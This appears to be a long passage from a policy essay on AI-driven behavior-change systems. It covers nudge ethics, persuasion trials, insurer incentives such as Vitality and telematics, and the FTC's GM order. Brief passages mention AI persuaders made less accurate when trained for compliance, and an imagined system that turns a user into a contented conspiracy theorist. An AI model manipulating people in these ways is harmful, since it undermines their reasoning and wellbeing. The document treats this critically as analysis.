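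Approaches that changed more minds did not generally win more signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, or practically zero, across 15 combinations of model and instructions. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. Helping people plan when and how to act won more signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

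That last finding is relevant to health because most people who get a reminder to walk already believe walking is good for them, so they are more like supporters who haven't signed yet than opponents. A good conversational coach might therefore achieve more than PEARL's one-line messages. But signing a petition takes a minute and happens once, whereas a walking habit has to continue through bad weather and long workdays. The researchers also paid people to have these conversations, and an operator would have to get their attention some other way.

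### Were people better off?

People can follow an AI's advice without benefiting from it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76 percent of the first group said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 60 percent of the controls, but the first group's well-being was no better.

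Satisfaction is hard to measure too. In PEARL's exit survey, 37 percent of the learning group rated the messages' customization favorably, against 27 percent of the random group. But among people who had received no messages, 11 percent also rated the customization favorably, and 49 percent said they would recommend the messages to friends or family. Only about 28 percent of those analyzed answered the survey.

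The diabetes trial is better evidence because its participants had a real alternative to compare with. EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients* reports that 46.5 percent of the app group would have preferred a human coach, while 31.5 percent of the coached group would have preferred the app. An insurer or employer looking only at costs and success rates would still choose the app.

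None of these trials followed people long enough to count heart attacks, and the diabetes trial measured risk factors over one year. The researchers also did not ask people months later whether they were glad the system had changed their habits. That question would be an imperfect test because the software may also change what people want, but the answers would reveal some failures that step counts miss.

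### What small effects mean for the choice of operator

An effect too small for any one person to notice can be worth a lot to an operator. Suppose an insurer's messages lower medical claims by $5 per member per year. No member would care much about $5, but an insurer with a million members would save $5 million a year, and the messages cost very little to send. The insurer has a strong reason to keep improving the system, while each member has hardly any reason to examine it.

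The same arithmetic applies to harm. If messages that favor cheaper care lead one member in 200 to put off a doctor's visit they needed, that is 5,000 people in a million.

More persuasive systems make a badly chosen goal more dangerous. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Further training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 percent. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models less accurate. An operator that rewards its AI coach for getting people to comply could make it more effective but less accurate.

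Because the effects fade, an operator's power depends on how often it can reach people as well as on the quality of its software. A nonprofit with an excellent AI coach that people open twice may change behavior less than a platform with a mediocre one that they see every morning.

Small effects are also hard for outsiders to detect. PEARL needed an estimated 1,392 people per group to detect a difference of 200 steps a day. Halving the difference quadruples the number required, so detecting a difference of 50 steps would take 16 times as many people, or about 22,000 per group. Few outside researchers could recruit that many without the operator's help.

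## What would make it legitimate to steer people with AI?

Saving $5 a member by sending messages gives an insurer a motive to influence how its members eat or drive, but not the right to do so. Thaler and Sunstein's account of when steering is acceptable is the best known, and they developed it with cafeterias and pension plans in mind.

### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

Some steering is unavoidable, as Thaler and Sunstein argued in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003). A cafeteria has to put some dish first, and a pension plan needs a rule for workers who never fill in the form. Since these arrangements affect choices anyway, Thaler and Sunstein wanted companies and governments to pick ones that improve people's lives while leaving every option open.

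This argument only partly applies to behavior-change systems. A cafeteria can't avoid having a layout, but an operator can always send no messages, as Google did for one of the four groups in its PEARL trial. A conversational coach is closer to the cafeteria, because when someone asks what to have for dinner, it has to mention some food first. An operator that sends messages nobody requested needs a further justification.

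Thaler and Sunstein's standard is that nudges should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves." Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which picks the route after the driver has picked the destination. In one of his invented examples, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication but sometimes forgets. His doctor's text messages solve the problem, and he is glad to get them. In another, Joan, a student, drinks more than she would like. She cuts back after her university tells students, truthfully, that four in five of them drink no more than twice a month. Sunstein thinks many people have trouble with self-control, and 70 percent of the roughly 200 people in an informal online survey agreed that they did.

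Luke and Joan both wanted the result before anyone nudged them. In Sunstein's harder example, an automatic rule puts Mary in a cheap health plan with limited coverage, and she likes it and stays. She would also have liked an expensive, comprehensive plan and stayed in it if the rule had put her there. Mary's own judgment can't settle which rule to use, because she would approve of either one. Sunstein accepts this and suggests that whoever sets the rule should examine people's welfare directly, or find out what well-informed people pick when they have to make an active choice. Mary's judgment would still rule out any plan she came to dislike.

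### Objections to the argument

The economist Robert Sugden thinks cases like Mary's are a more serious problem than that. In *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, Sugden (2017) argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of that phrase, and that their book would have been less persuasive if they had kept to either. The first reading relies on people's later opinions, so any nudge that changes a decision can be said to make the person better off. Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* quotes this point from Sugden's reply. The second reading relies on a stable preference hidden beneath people's mistakes, but Sugden sees no psychological basis for believing that such preferences exist.

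This is a practical problem for software that learns. An insurer could steer Mary into whichever plan earned it the most and she might still thank it, much as the imaginary system that Carroll and colleagues describe turned Bob into a contented conspiracy theorist. People's satisfaction afterward is therefore weak evidence that the steering was legitimate, and what they agreed to beforehand has to count for more.

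Planners also make mistakes. In lectures at Yale in 2012, Sunstein discussed the objection that people who design nudges may make the same errors as everyone else. He found such objections plausible but too abstract to decide particular cases. There are concrete examples of errors, however, such as PEARL's poorly rated messages about places to walk. Software can repeat a mistake to a million people, far more than a cafeteria manager affects by misjudging the customers in one building.

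The objection to steering that has received the most philosophical attention is that it can bypass a person's reasoning, a common description of manipulation. *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) defines manipulation as influence that fails to respect people's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice." It differs from coercion, which works openly through threats or force, and from lying, which requires a false statement. Manipulation can be entirely truthful. For example, a doctor might tell a patient that a drug will halve their yearly risk of a stroke, knowing that the risk would fall only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 and that the patient would probably decline if they heard those numbers. Sunstein considers this mildly manipulative, though perhaps justified if it saves lives.

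Some philosophers count an influence as manipulative only if it is hidden, or only if it tends to work against the person's interests. Sunstein rejects the second condition, because someone can be manipulated into giving up smoking. He thinks a good cause such as better health may excuse manipulation, but the influence is still manipulative.

He is more relaxed about messages about what others do, provided they are true. The wording still matters. Someone who quickly reads NudgeRank's message about nine in ten active participants averaging 5,000 steps might conclude that nearly everybody walks that much, although the trial average was well below 5,000. The word "active" keeps the sentence true, but a message that depends on readers missing that word would come close to trickery.

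In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein guard against this with the publicity principle, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. It forbids a government to adopt any policy it could not or would not defend openly to its citizens, and they recommend it to companies too. In *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2*, Sunstein (2025) still holds that a nudge is hard to object to on ethical grounds if it has a legitimate aim, is fully transparent and is subject to public scrutiny.

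The evidence doesn't clearly support some critics' objection that nudges stop working once people know about them. Bang, Shu and Weber (2018) studied people's reactions to designs such as smaller plates at a buffet and concluded that disclosure did not make the designs less effective. An operator that wants to keep its methods secret should therefore have to show that secrecy is necessary.

### Hypernudges

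The publicity principle is easiest to apply to something everyone can see. In *'Hypernudge'* (2016), the legal scholar Karen Yeung contrasted a speed hump with Google Maps. A speed hump slows every vehicle that crosses it, including ambulances, while Google Maps makes a suggestion to one driver. Drivers can disregard either, but only Google Maps responds by calculating a new suggestion from the car's position and live traffic data.

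Yeung calls this kind of adaptive guidance a hypernudge. Software uses a continuous stream of data to keep rearranging the options each person sees, based on that person's behavior and on trends in the whole population. The operator also receives the data and can store them and use them for other purposes. A hypernudge lets a company change what millions of people see at once, whereas a speed hump acts on one or two vehicles at a time.

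The small effects of NudgeRank and PEARL don't support Yeung's description of hypernudges as extraordinarily powerful. But her argument doesn't depend only on their power, because personalization also weakens the older defense of nudging in at least three ways.

Personalized nudges are harder for anyone else to check. Customers in a cafeteria all see the same counter, so they can discuss it, complain together or send a photograph to a newspaper. A worker who gets a message on her phone does not know what her colleagues received. Even the operator may not know why the software chose it. Publishing the whole message library would be of limited help, because the harm may depend on who gets which message, as it did with the chatbot therapist trained by Williams and colleagues. To satisfy the publicity principle, an operator would have to disclose the reward its software maximizes and how the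 results differ between groups.

Refusal also offers less protection against a system that learns. A cafeteria counter that puts fruit before cake stays the same when someone takes the cake, but a learning system can use an ignored message to choose a more persuasive one next time. The person can still refuse each message, but refusing doesn't end the attempt to persuade them.

Consent also becomes harder to obtain. Yeung cites an estimate that people would need 244 hours a year to read every privacy policy they accept. Even a diligent reader couldn't learn what an operator will do with the data if the operator hasn't decided yet. In 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week to test whether emotions spread between them, and it later argued that they had consented by accepting its terms of service. Yeung thinks Facebook probably hadn't imagined the experiment when it wrote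 those terms. She also argues that agreeing to share data is different from agreeing to be deceived. A cafeteria could post a sign saying that it displays healthy food prominently to help people choose it, and customers who disliked this could eat elsewhere, but few app operators explain their methods so plainly.

### AI that helps people choose

Sunstein (2025), in *Brave new world?*, is more hopeful about personalization. He proposes AI "choice engines" that recommend products such as cars or pension plans based on a person's circumstances and preferences. He favors them because uniform nudges can do harm. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than people who struggle with it, and may leave those who struggle eating as before but feeling "sad and ashamed." Some households would pay not to receive reports on their energy use. In one large sample, people would have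 paid about $1 on average to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. Sunstein concludes that a nudge can improve average behavior and still leave people worse off overall. Software that sent each nudge only to those who wanted and needed it could do better.

Consent is also easier to claim for a choice engine than for a system that sends unrequested messages, because the person usually starts by asking the engine something. The answer can still be dishonest, and Sunstein warns that self-interested designers could exploit people's biases instead of correcting them, for example by steering workers into pension plans with high fees. He wants legal safeguards against this, and the European Union already bans some manipulative AI. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (Sunstein, 2025), he recommends that lawmakers start by prohibiting the most egregious practices, because a general legal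 right against manipulation would be hard to define.

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a response to Sunstein's later paper *Liberal AI*, raises a different worry, that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works well. If its advice is nearly always better than a person's own judgment, the person may lose the will to overrule it, even though they are still free to.

One alternative is to teach people skills, which psychologists call boosting. A coach could show someone how to read a food label or plan a week of meals, and the person would still have the skill after deleting the app. Sunstein sees less conflict between the two approaches. In an essay published by SABE, a society for behavioral economists, he points out that many nudges, such as calorie labels and risk warnings, are educational.

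Teaching respects people's reasoning more than steering does, but it can't replace all steering. Luke already knows he should take his pills, and a lesson about heart disease wouldn't help him remember them. Evidence on calorie labels also suggests that information may be least useful to the people who most need help. Still, when teaching a skill would work, an operator should have to explain why it prefers to send reminders indefinitely. A company that earns money whenever people return to its app has a reason to prefer reminders.

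### Five tests for an operator

These arguments suggest five tests of whether an operator may steer people:

- Authorization: someone with the standing to do so has given the operator the right to steer these people toward this goal. Mary's case makes this necessary, because when people would be content with several outcomes, somebody has to choose among them. The right can come from the person, as when a patient asks a doctor for help, or from a law.
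- Consent: each person has agreed to this use of their data for this purpose, before the steering starts. Later satisfaction doesn't count, since the system may have produced it.
- Openness: the operator discloses its aim, its own financial interest, the reward its software maximizes and the kinds of influence it uses. This is the publicity principle adapted to software that treats everyone differently.
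- Leaving without penalty: people can stop the steering easily and lose nothing else by doing so. Thaler and Sunstein's defense depends on options staying open, and an option that costs $600 is open only to those who can spare the money.
- Contesting: people can challenge a message, the data behind it or the goal itself, and someone with the power to change the system has to respond. Planners make mistakes, and the people they steer are often the first to notice. *Trusting nudges* (2018), which reports an international survey, likewise recommends developing nudges openly and giving the public a chance to raise concerns.

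Openness supports the other four, because people can't agree to, leave or challenge something they don't know about. Authorization and consent can partly substitute for each other. A health ministry doesn't need every driver's permission to put up a billboard about seat belts, because the law gives it that job, but a company without a public mandate has to rely on consent. The case for individual consent is much stronger when a message draws on someone's medical records than when everyone sees the same billboard.

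Passing the tests doesn't show that a system does any good. An operator could pass all five with messages that nobody reads.

### One message from four senders

Suppose Dana, a warehouse worker, gets this message on her phone: "Losing ten pounds would lower your risk of diabetes. Want help making a plan?" The table gives invented but plausible facts about four possible senders.

| Test | A weight-loss app Dana chose | Her employer | A public health agency | A social media platform |
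|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Dana asked for help losing weight | None; her contract covers her work | A law on preventing diabetes | None |
| Consent | Given for this purpose | Given to get $600 off her insurance | Not sought | General terms accepted years ago |
| Openness | Explains its fee and how it picks messages | Mentions her health but not its medical bills | Publishes its aims, methods and results | Conceals that a drug company paid |
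| Leaving | Cancels whenever she likes | Loses the $600 | Blocks the messages at no cost | Has to give up her account |
| Contesting | Can change the goal or ask for a human review | Can complain to the managers who bought the program | Can go to an ombudsman or her representative | Can fill in a form that nobody reads |

The app passes every test, the agency fails only on consent, and the platform fails every test. The agency could fix its failure by asking Dana before using her records. The employer's message is the most awkward for her because she may wonder whether her weight will affect her next promotion, and she can't easily tell her employer to stay out of it.

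The results depend on the arrangements as well as the type of institution. The employer would do much better if it dropped the $600 and paid an independent clinic that workers could approach on their own and that didn't tell managers who had come. The app would do worse if it secretly sold Dana's weight to insurers. People need to be able to contest the advice even when the sender means well. If Dana is pregnant or recovering from an eating disorder, the advice could harm her, and she needs a way to stop it that doesn't depend on the software detecting her condition.

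### Whom people accept nudges from

Surveys can help check these tests by showing what people care about when they judge a nudge. Sunstein reports strong majorities in favor of nudges toward healthy living in countries including the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Australia. But people may partly be approving of nudges for other people, so Gold, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, asked 872 Americans and 843 Britons about nudges aimed at their own behavior. On average, participants accepted all but one, in which a bank would automatically enroll customers in investments and require paperwork to opt out. They preferred nudges whose workings were easy to see, which supports the openness test, but whether they expected a nudge to work mattered at least as much.

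Approval also depends on who introduces the nudge. Evers, Marchiori and colleagues (2018), in *Citizen approval of nudging interventions promoting healthy eating*, surveyed 1,441 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, France, Italy, Poland and Bulgaria. They described three nudges, such as displaying healthy food at eye level, and asked respondents how much they would approve of each if the food industry, policy makers or independent experts introduced it. The average rating was 5.13 out of 7. Compared with policy makers' nudges, experts' scored an estimated 0.66 points higher and the food industry's 0.40 points higher. Differences in trust accounted for about 69 percent of the experts' lead but only 23 percent of the industry's. Perhaps people expect shops to arrange their own shelves and see less reason for politicians to do it.

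*Whom Do We Trust on Social Policy Interventions?* (Osman et al., 2018) found a similar preference for experts among 689 Americans and 978 Britons. Participants trusted scientists more than a government working group, even when the scientists' nudges were fictitious and the government's were real. An operator could exploit that trust by putting a medical advisory board on its website.

People seem to judge nudges largely by motive. In a study described by UCLA Anderson Review, Bang and colleagues attributed the same smaller plates to a restaurant, a government cafeteria or a close friend, and found that the designer's perceived intentions mattered more than the designer's identity. In interviews for *Under consumers' scrutiny* (2015), people generally said they wouldn't mind who was behind a healthy-eating nudge if the intention was good, though some trusted doctors, dietitians and nutritionists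 more. UCLA Anderson Review also reports research in which people rated a nudge as more ethical when its supporters shared their politics. A government program could therefore lose many people's approval after an election even if its messages stayed the same.

These results are at best a rough guide to how people would view a behavior-change system. Evers and colleagues recruited participants through websites that pay people for small online tasks, and only 37 percent were women. The nudges they described also needed no personal data. Someone who is happy for a supermarket to put apples by the till may feel differently about letting it keep years of data on their weight and sleep.

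## Do insurers gain more from healthier members or from choosing healthy ones?

Insurers pay for illness and crashes, so when preventing one costs less than the claim would have, the insurer can keep part of the savings and return the rest as lower premiums or rewards. In *How AI-powered solutions enable preventive health at scale*, Adrian Gore argues that insurers are among the few businesses that can make money from better health, which lets them pay for the rewards that encourage it. Gore runs Discovery, the South African insurance group that owns Vitality.

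An article published by the Society of Actuaries (2018) makes a similar argument, describing government as probably the only other party with as direct a stake in people's well-being as insurers. The article adds that most insurers still rely on choosing and pricing their customers carefully at the start. If an insurer's members cost it an average of $5,000 a year, an exercise program might lower that to $4,800, but so might advertising in running magazines, by attracting people who are already fit. The insurer saves $200 per member either way, but the advertising only moves healthy people from one insurer to another without making anyone healthier.

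Discovery expects to gain from both. Discovery's *Incentivise positive change*, a web page from about 2020, lists lower claims among the business benefits of rewarding healthy behavior. It also lists "positive selection and lower lapses," which means attracting lower-risk customers and keeping them. Discovery lists the same benefits for its car insurance.

### Vitality's rewards and its AI

Vitality's members earn points for exercise, health checks and other healthy activities. Points raise their status from Bronze to Silver, Gold and Platinum, and a higher status brings better rewards. Depending on the country, these include discounted flights and cash back on healthy groceries.

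One reward works more like a fine, because members pay more when they are less active. In 2018, British members could get an Apple Watch for £29 up front and up to £12.50 a month for two years. Members who earned 160 activity points in a month, for example by walking 12,500 steps on 20 days, paid nothing for that month. The idea comes from research suggesting that people work harder to avoid losing money than to gain it.

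Google Cloud's *Vitality and Google Partner to Bring AI-Powered Health Solutions to Millions* (2025) announced Vitality AI, which combines Google's Gemini models with Vitality's health records. According to a Vitality brochure, the company's recommender estimates how much each possible action, such as a cancer screening, a daily walk or an earlier bedtime, would improve a member's long-term health and how likely the member is to do it. *Vitality launches AI insights and platform with Google* (Thomas, 2025) reports that new insurance claims feed into the system, often within minutes, so it may register a member's knee injury when the clinic sends its bill.

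Gore told the launch audience that Vitality wanted to find "the action that has the most value for that individual." According to Thomas, the system also predicts what will happen if a member does or doesn't change, and calculates how much the difference is worth to the insurer. That amount may be small even when the member would benefit greatly, such as from treatment for a painful condition they would otherwise put up with. The brochure promises insurers better "actuarial outcomes" as well as healthier members.

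Vitality brought the system to US employers in September 2026. Randall reports that more than 210,000 people had received a recommendation from it since June 2025, and that 54 percent had completed at least one recommended action. Among the roughly 1,500 members who kept up a personalized steps program for at least five weeks, daily steps rose from about 4,900 to 6,900. There was no control group, so it is unclear how much of the increase the program caused. In Google's PEARL trial, people who received no messages also walked more after they joined.

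### What the savings figures measure

Vitality's main pitch to employers is that its clients' medical claims were 4 percent lower, for a 180 percent return on investment. Both figures come from a study Vitality published in February 2024, before Vitality AI existed. The company's analysts used five years of medical claims from five employers, covering about 40,000 people, and left out drug costs. They matched highly engaged members with less engaged ones of the same age, sex, region, family role and number of chronic conditions. The highly engaged members cost $462 less a year.

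Independent actuaries at Arbital Health reviewed the study and found the calculations reasonable, according to Vitality (2024). But that doesn't rule out a selection effect. The matching would treat two 50-year-old men with diabetes as equivalent even if one walks every morning and never misses a pill, while the other is depressed and skips his appointments. The walker would probably have had lower bills even without Vitality. Serious illness can also cause low engagement, because someone having chemotherapy is unlikely to earn points at the gym. In a randomized trial at the University of Illinois, people who joined a wellness program had lower medical bills even before it began.

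Vitality points out that the study may understate the savings, because the less engaged members also used the program a little. But selection inflates the estimate, and the study can't show which error is larger. The five employers had also used Vitality for at least seven years, and employers that saw no benefit may have left sooner.

Even the size of the return is unclear. Vitality also describes it as "1.8 times." If that means $1.80 in savings for every dollar spent, the employer's profit is 80 cents, which most accountants would call an 80 percent return.

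Vitality's third figure concerns sorting members by risk. Members with a higher Vitality status had 15 percent lower claims costs after adjustment for risk, and a company called the Validation Institute endorsed the result. Validation Institute's *Vitality Group* calls status a "credible risk classifier," meaning that it helps predict who will cost more. Vitality (2025) promotes status to employers and health plans as a way to "segment risk" and to tie premiums or patients' share of their medical bills to their efforts. A program could do both without changing anyone's health, because status can predict lower costs without causing them.

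Gore writes that Discovery's data prove that changing behavior changes health, but he relies on a similar comparison. People aged 45 to 65 who went from no exercise to a high level had a 58 percent lower risk of death, but people with failing hearts or undiagnosed cancer rarely take up vigorous exercise.

### Outside studies of the rewards

Researchers outside Vitality have found signs that its rewards change behavior, mostly in studies without random assignment. Discovery commissioned the largest of these studies from RAND Europe, a nonprofit research institute. *Incentives and physical activity* (Hafner, Pollard and van Stolk, 2018) analyzed 422,643 Vitality members in Britain, the United States and South Africa, 91,000 of whom had taken the Apple Watch offer. It compared the same people before and after they got the watch to remove fixed differences between members, such as a lifelong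 love of sports. Members with the watch offer recorded exercise on 34 percent more days, or 4.8 extra days a month, than members who had only Vitality's ordinary weekly rewards.

People may have bought the watch because they had just resolved to get fit, and comparing them with themselves can't rule that out. The study also measured recorded exercise, and someone with a new watch and a monthly bill to avoid has good reason to record every walk. Hafner and colleagues left out anyone who had since quit Vitality, which may have removed some of the people who lost interest.

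The study found large gains among obese, inactive members who took the offer, from 1.8 extra active days a month in the United States to 5.7 in Britain, but these members were much less likely to take it. The offer therefore seems to help some people who need it but to appeal most to those who need it least, which would also suit an insurer hoping to attract healthy customers.

*The Vitality Active Rewards with Apple Watch Benefit* (Romanelli, Parkinson and colleagues, 2023), a later RAND Europe study that was also observational, followed British members through September 2022. It found that members had 40 percent more active days with their first watch offer, but only 13 percent more with a second and 11 percent more with a third. The first gain seemed to last after the offer ended.

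A randomized trial of Vitality's grocery rewards had a more disappointing result. Members in South Africa normally got 10 percent cash back on healthy food, and could raise it to 25 percent by completing a questionnaire and a health check. Gopalan, Shaw and colleagues (2019), in *Use of financial incentives and text message feedback to increase healthy food*, analyzed 2,841 members who had stayed at 10 percent. Some were randomly assigned to get 25 percent without doing anything, some to get a bonus that shrank when they bought unhealthy food, and some to get weekly texts listing how much they had spent on healthy and unhealthy food. None of this produced a statistically significant change in what people bought. Healthy food made up about a quarter of grocery spending in every group.

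Earlier studies without random assignment had linked bigger cash-back payments to healthier shopping. The most likely explanation for their conflict with the trial is that people who complete a health check to earn more cash back already care more about their diet. The trial doesn't show that the whole grocery program is useless, because everyone in the trial got at least 10 percent cash back and participants were among Vitality's less engaged members. Vitality staff co-wrote the paper, even though its result didn't help the company commercially.

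### Who collects the savings from prevention

Even when prevention works, the insurer that pays for it may not benefit. Suppose a program costs $400 per member today and saves $100 a year in medical bills from the fifth year through the fourteenth. The savings total $1,000, but economists discount them because money that arrives later is worth less. At a rate of 3 percent a year, the $100 saved in year 5 is worth $100 ÷ 1.03⁵, or about $86 today, and all ten years of savings are worth about $758. For society as a whole, the program is worth more than the $400 it costs.

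Now suppose the insurer keeps 80 percent of its members each year. After five years, about a third (0.8⁵) remain, so the expected saving in year 5 falls from $86 to $28. By year 14, about 4 percent remain. The ten years of savings are worth about $116 to this insurer, so it would not spend $400. The table shows how the answer changes with turnover, the rate at which members leave.

| Members kept each year | Share left in year 5 | Value of savings to the insurer |
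|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | $116 |
| 90% | 59% | $299 |
| 95% | 77% | $477 |
| 100% | 100% | $758 |

The insurer would break even if it kept about 93 percent of its members each year. When members leave, the later savings go to the insurers they join next. If every insurer paid for the program, each would gain from healthy people who joined from its rivals, and all of them could save more than they spent. But any single insurer would gain even more by letting the others pay.

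Evidence from car insurance suggests that keeping 80 percent of customers each year is realistic for some insurers. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) reports that 5 to 20 percent of a large US car insurer's customers left every six months, which implies that it kept roughly 64 to 90 percent over a full year. Long-standing customers tended to leave less often. Health insurance has its own causes of turnover. Many Americans get it through a job and may lose it when they change employers, and most move to Medicare at 65, just when preventing heart disease would start to save the most.

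Prevention programs run by private health insurers also seem to need time. Wanni Arachchige Dona, Angeles and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of chronic disease prevention programs implemented by private health insurers*, reviewed 29 studies and found that programs lasting at least two years tended to have more durable benefits. They rated 24 of the studies weak. Only four of the 29 were randomized trials, and six concerned Discovery. The review's main funder was an Australian health insurer, which had no reason to want the evidence rated weak.

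Turnover should push insurers toward measures that pay off quickly, such as flu shots or help taking prescribed drugs, and give them a reason to reward members for staying. An insurer that raised its retention from 80 to 95 percent would find the $400 program worth buying. Loyalty rewards can therefore make prevention worthwhile for insurers, but they also make it costlier for members to leave a program they dislike.

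Life insurers face less of this problem because their policies can last for decades, and they gain whenever a customer dies later than expected. Vitality's *Claims and Benefits Report 2019* describes a British life policy with an initial discount of up to 50 percent and a premium that changes each year with the member's engagement. According to Vitality (2025), members with this arrangement are less likely to cancel. A life insurer still has little financial reason to prevent conditions that make life worse without shortening it, such as arthritis or deafness. If it also sells annuities, which pay customers an income until they die, it loses money on those customers when they live longer than expected.

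A national health insurer that covers everyone comes closest to the bottom row of the table. Few of its members leave except by dying or emigrating, so it keeps nearly all the savings from making them healthier, and it can't profit by leaving sick people to a competitor.

### What happens when a car insurer watches its customers

Driving suits insurers better than diet, because a driver who slows down is less likely to crash that same day. Jin and Vasserman studied an early program of telematics, the recording of how people drive and sending of that data to an insurer or carmaker. Their data cover more than a million drivers in 22 US states between 2012 and 2016. New customers could plug a device into their cars for up to six months in return for a small immediate discount and the chance of a larger one later. The device recorded mileage, night driving, high speeds and hard braking. It beeped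 when it detected driving that would hurt the customer's score, and the insurer sent reminders by text or app. Roughly 10 to 20 percent of new customers completed the program.

The economists had no record of drivers' claims from before they joined, so they compared each driver's claims during monitoring with the same driver's claims afterward, using unmonitored customers to account for other changes over time. Drivers filed about 30 percent fewer claims while monitored. This figure includes only the improvement that ended with monitoring. If some people learned to drive better and kept it up, the method would count them as having been safe drivers from the start.

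Safer drivers were also more likely to volunteer. In the six months after monitoring, people who had completed it had 22 percent fewer claims than people who had never taken part. Scores predicted later claims well. The best-scoring drivers had 60 percent fewer claims than the average non-participant, and the worst-scoring drivers had 40 percent more. Jin and Vasserman estimate that better driving explains 64 percent of the gap in claims during the monitored period and differences between the two groups of people explain the rest.

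The 30 percent figure would probably be lower if everyone had to take part, because people who refuse a device may be less able or willing to change how they drive. It also reflects a strong incentive, since a few months of safe driving could earn a discount that lasted for years. A permanent program might have a weaker effect each month but produce more safe driving in total.

Safer driving raises the insurer's profit by reducing claims. Sorting drivers more accurately by risk also raises it, even if nobody drives more safely, because the insurer alone knows their driving scores. Suppose a careful driver costs $500 a year to insure, but competitors can't tell her apart from riskier drivers and would charge her $700. The insurer with her score can charge $650. She saves $50, the insurer earns $150, and a competitor loses one of its best customers.

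NBER's summary of the study, *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), estimates that the program was worth about $13 per driver per year, after adding customers' benefits to the insurer's extra profit and subtracting its rivals' lost profit. Almost two-thirds of that came from safer driving, and the rest from prices that matched people's risk more closely. The estimate doesn't fully count the losses of people hurt in crashes, so safer driving may be worth more. The average customer would have paid an estimated $93 to avoid being monitored, which helps explain why so few signed up.

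The researchers also used their model to simulate other policies. If the insurer had maximized its profit, it would have offered a bigger discount for signing up and then passed on less of the savings to drivers who proved safe. More people would have joined, and the total gain would have risen to about $21 per driver. If the insurer had been forced to share its data with competitors, monitored drivers would have paid lower premiums, but the insurer would have had less reason to pay people to join, and customers overall would have ended up worse off.

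That is a serious argument against making driving data public, but it depends on market conditions that have changed. Jin and Vasserman assumed that competitors had no monitoring programs, which was true until late 2016 in the three states they modeled. By 2017, insurers with more than 60 percent of the US market offered monitoring. With many insurers already collecting scores, giving drivers the right to take their own score to another insurer might help competition more and do less to discourage insurers from collecting scores.

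### The General Motors case

The customers in that study knew their insurer was monitoring them, but many drivers of General Motors (GM) cars apparently did not. GM's OnStar service had a feature called Smart Driver that gave people feedback on their driving. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that GM used a misleading process to sign people up, collected data on driving behavior and precise location from millions of vehicles, and sold it without drivers' consent.

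Some of the data went to consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on people and sell those files to other businesses. In letters about the case, the FTC (2026) said that GM had failed to disclose that it shared the data "for insurance purposes." An insurer could therefore obtain information from a feature meant to help drivers, even though the drivers had never agreed to share it with that insurer.

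Secret monitoring helps an insurer sort drivers by risk, but it doesn't make them drive more safely. People who don't know that hard braking could affect their premium have no reason to brake more gently to protect it. Smart Driver's feedback may have improved some people's driving, but selling the data did not improve it further. The sale also gave drivers a reason to distrust any feature presented as a way to help them.

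The FTC finalized its order in January 2026. It bans GM from giving driving and location data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must get people's express consent before collecting or sharing such data, except in cases such as emergencies, and must let them obtain and delete their data. The order settled the allegations, so no court ruled on them.

The insurers' trade association opposed the five-year ban. It argued that the ban would hurt consumers, limit competition in insurance based on driving data and burden smaller insurers, which presumably find it harder to build their own monitoring programs. The FTC replied that GM owners could still send their data directly to an insurer through an app or a plug-in device. This arrangement keeps the discounts available to anyone who wants them, though with some inconvenience, and makes it much harder for an insurer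 to monitor people without their knowledge.

### How insurers do on the five tests

An insurer's authority to steer customers' behavior depends on what the customer asked for. Someone who plugs in a telematics device has asked to be judged on their driving, and a member who joins a rewards program has invited some encouragement to exercise. Someone who only buys a health policy has asked for neither. In the United States, an employer often chooses the program, so workers may be offered coaching they never sought.

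The telematics program handled consent well because customers chose it separately and knew which behaviors it would record. Vitality's grocery trial relied more on general terms. Gopalan and colleagues explain that the trial needed no formal consent because of existing language in the membership agreement. Members could opt out beforehand, and 20 did. The risk to them was small because nobody could earn less cash back than usual, but the same language could cover less generous experiments.

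Insurers have more trouble with openness. The telematics customers knew what the device measured but not how the insurer would use those measurements to set prices. Vitality AI lets members see which data led to a recommendation, which is useful and which few apps offer. To pass the test, Vitality would also have to tell members what each action is worth to the insurer, how much that value affects the ranking, and whether following or ignoring the advice can change what they pay. Members would have less to fear from the answer if the insurer kept coaching data from the people who set prices.

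Drivers could leave the telematics program without penalty for the first two months. After that, anyone who dropped out got the maximum surcharge on their next premium. This rule was meant to keep drivers with bad scores from quitting just before the insurer could use those scores, but it also means the program passed the test only for the first two months. Vitality's Apple Watch offer has a softer penalty, since members who stop exercising never pay more than the watch's retail price. With a British life policy, a member who loses interest in the program could face higher premiums for years.

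The right to contest a measurement matters most when the measurement affects a price. A driver who brakes hard to avoid a child may get the same score as one who was looking at a phone, and a member who stops earning points after an injury may look unmotivated. GM's customers can now get a copy of their data, which they need to dispute it. They also need someone at the insurer who can correct the score and refund the difference.

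## What happened when employers ran wellness programs?

American employers were trying to change their workers' habits long before AI coaches existed. *Section 12* of the 2024 employer survey by KFF, a health research organization, found that 79 percent of large firms with health benefits offered at least one wellness program, such as coaching or help with quitting smoking. Many hoped to save money, and a university and a chain of warehouse stores let researchers run randomized trials to test whether wellness programs did so. Neither program used software that learns, but an employer that buys an AI coach today also hopes that workers will join, change their habits and cost less.

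### The Illinois trial

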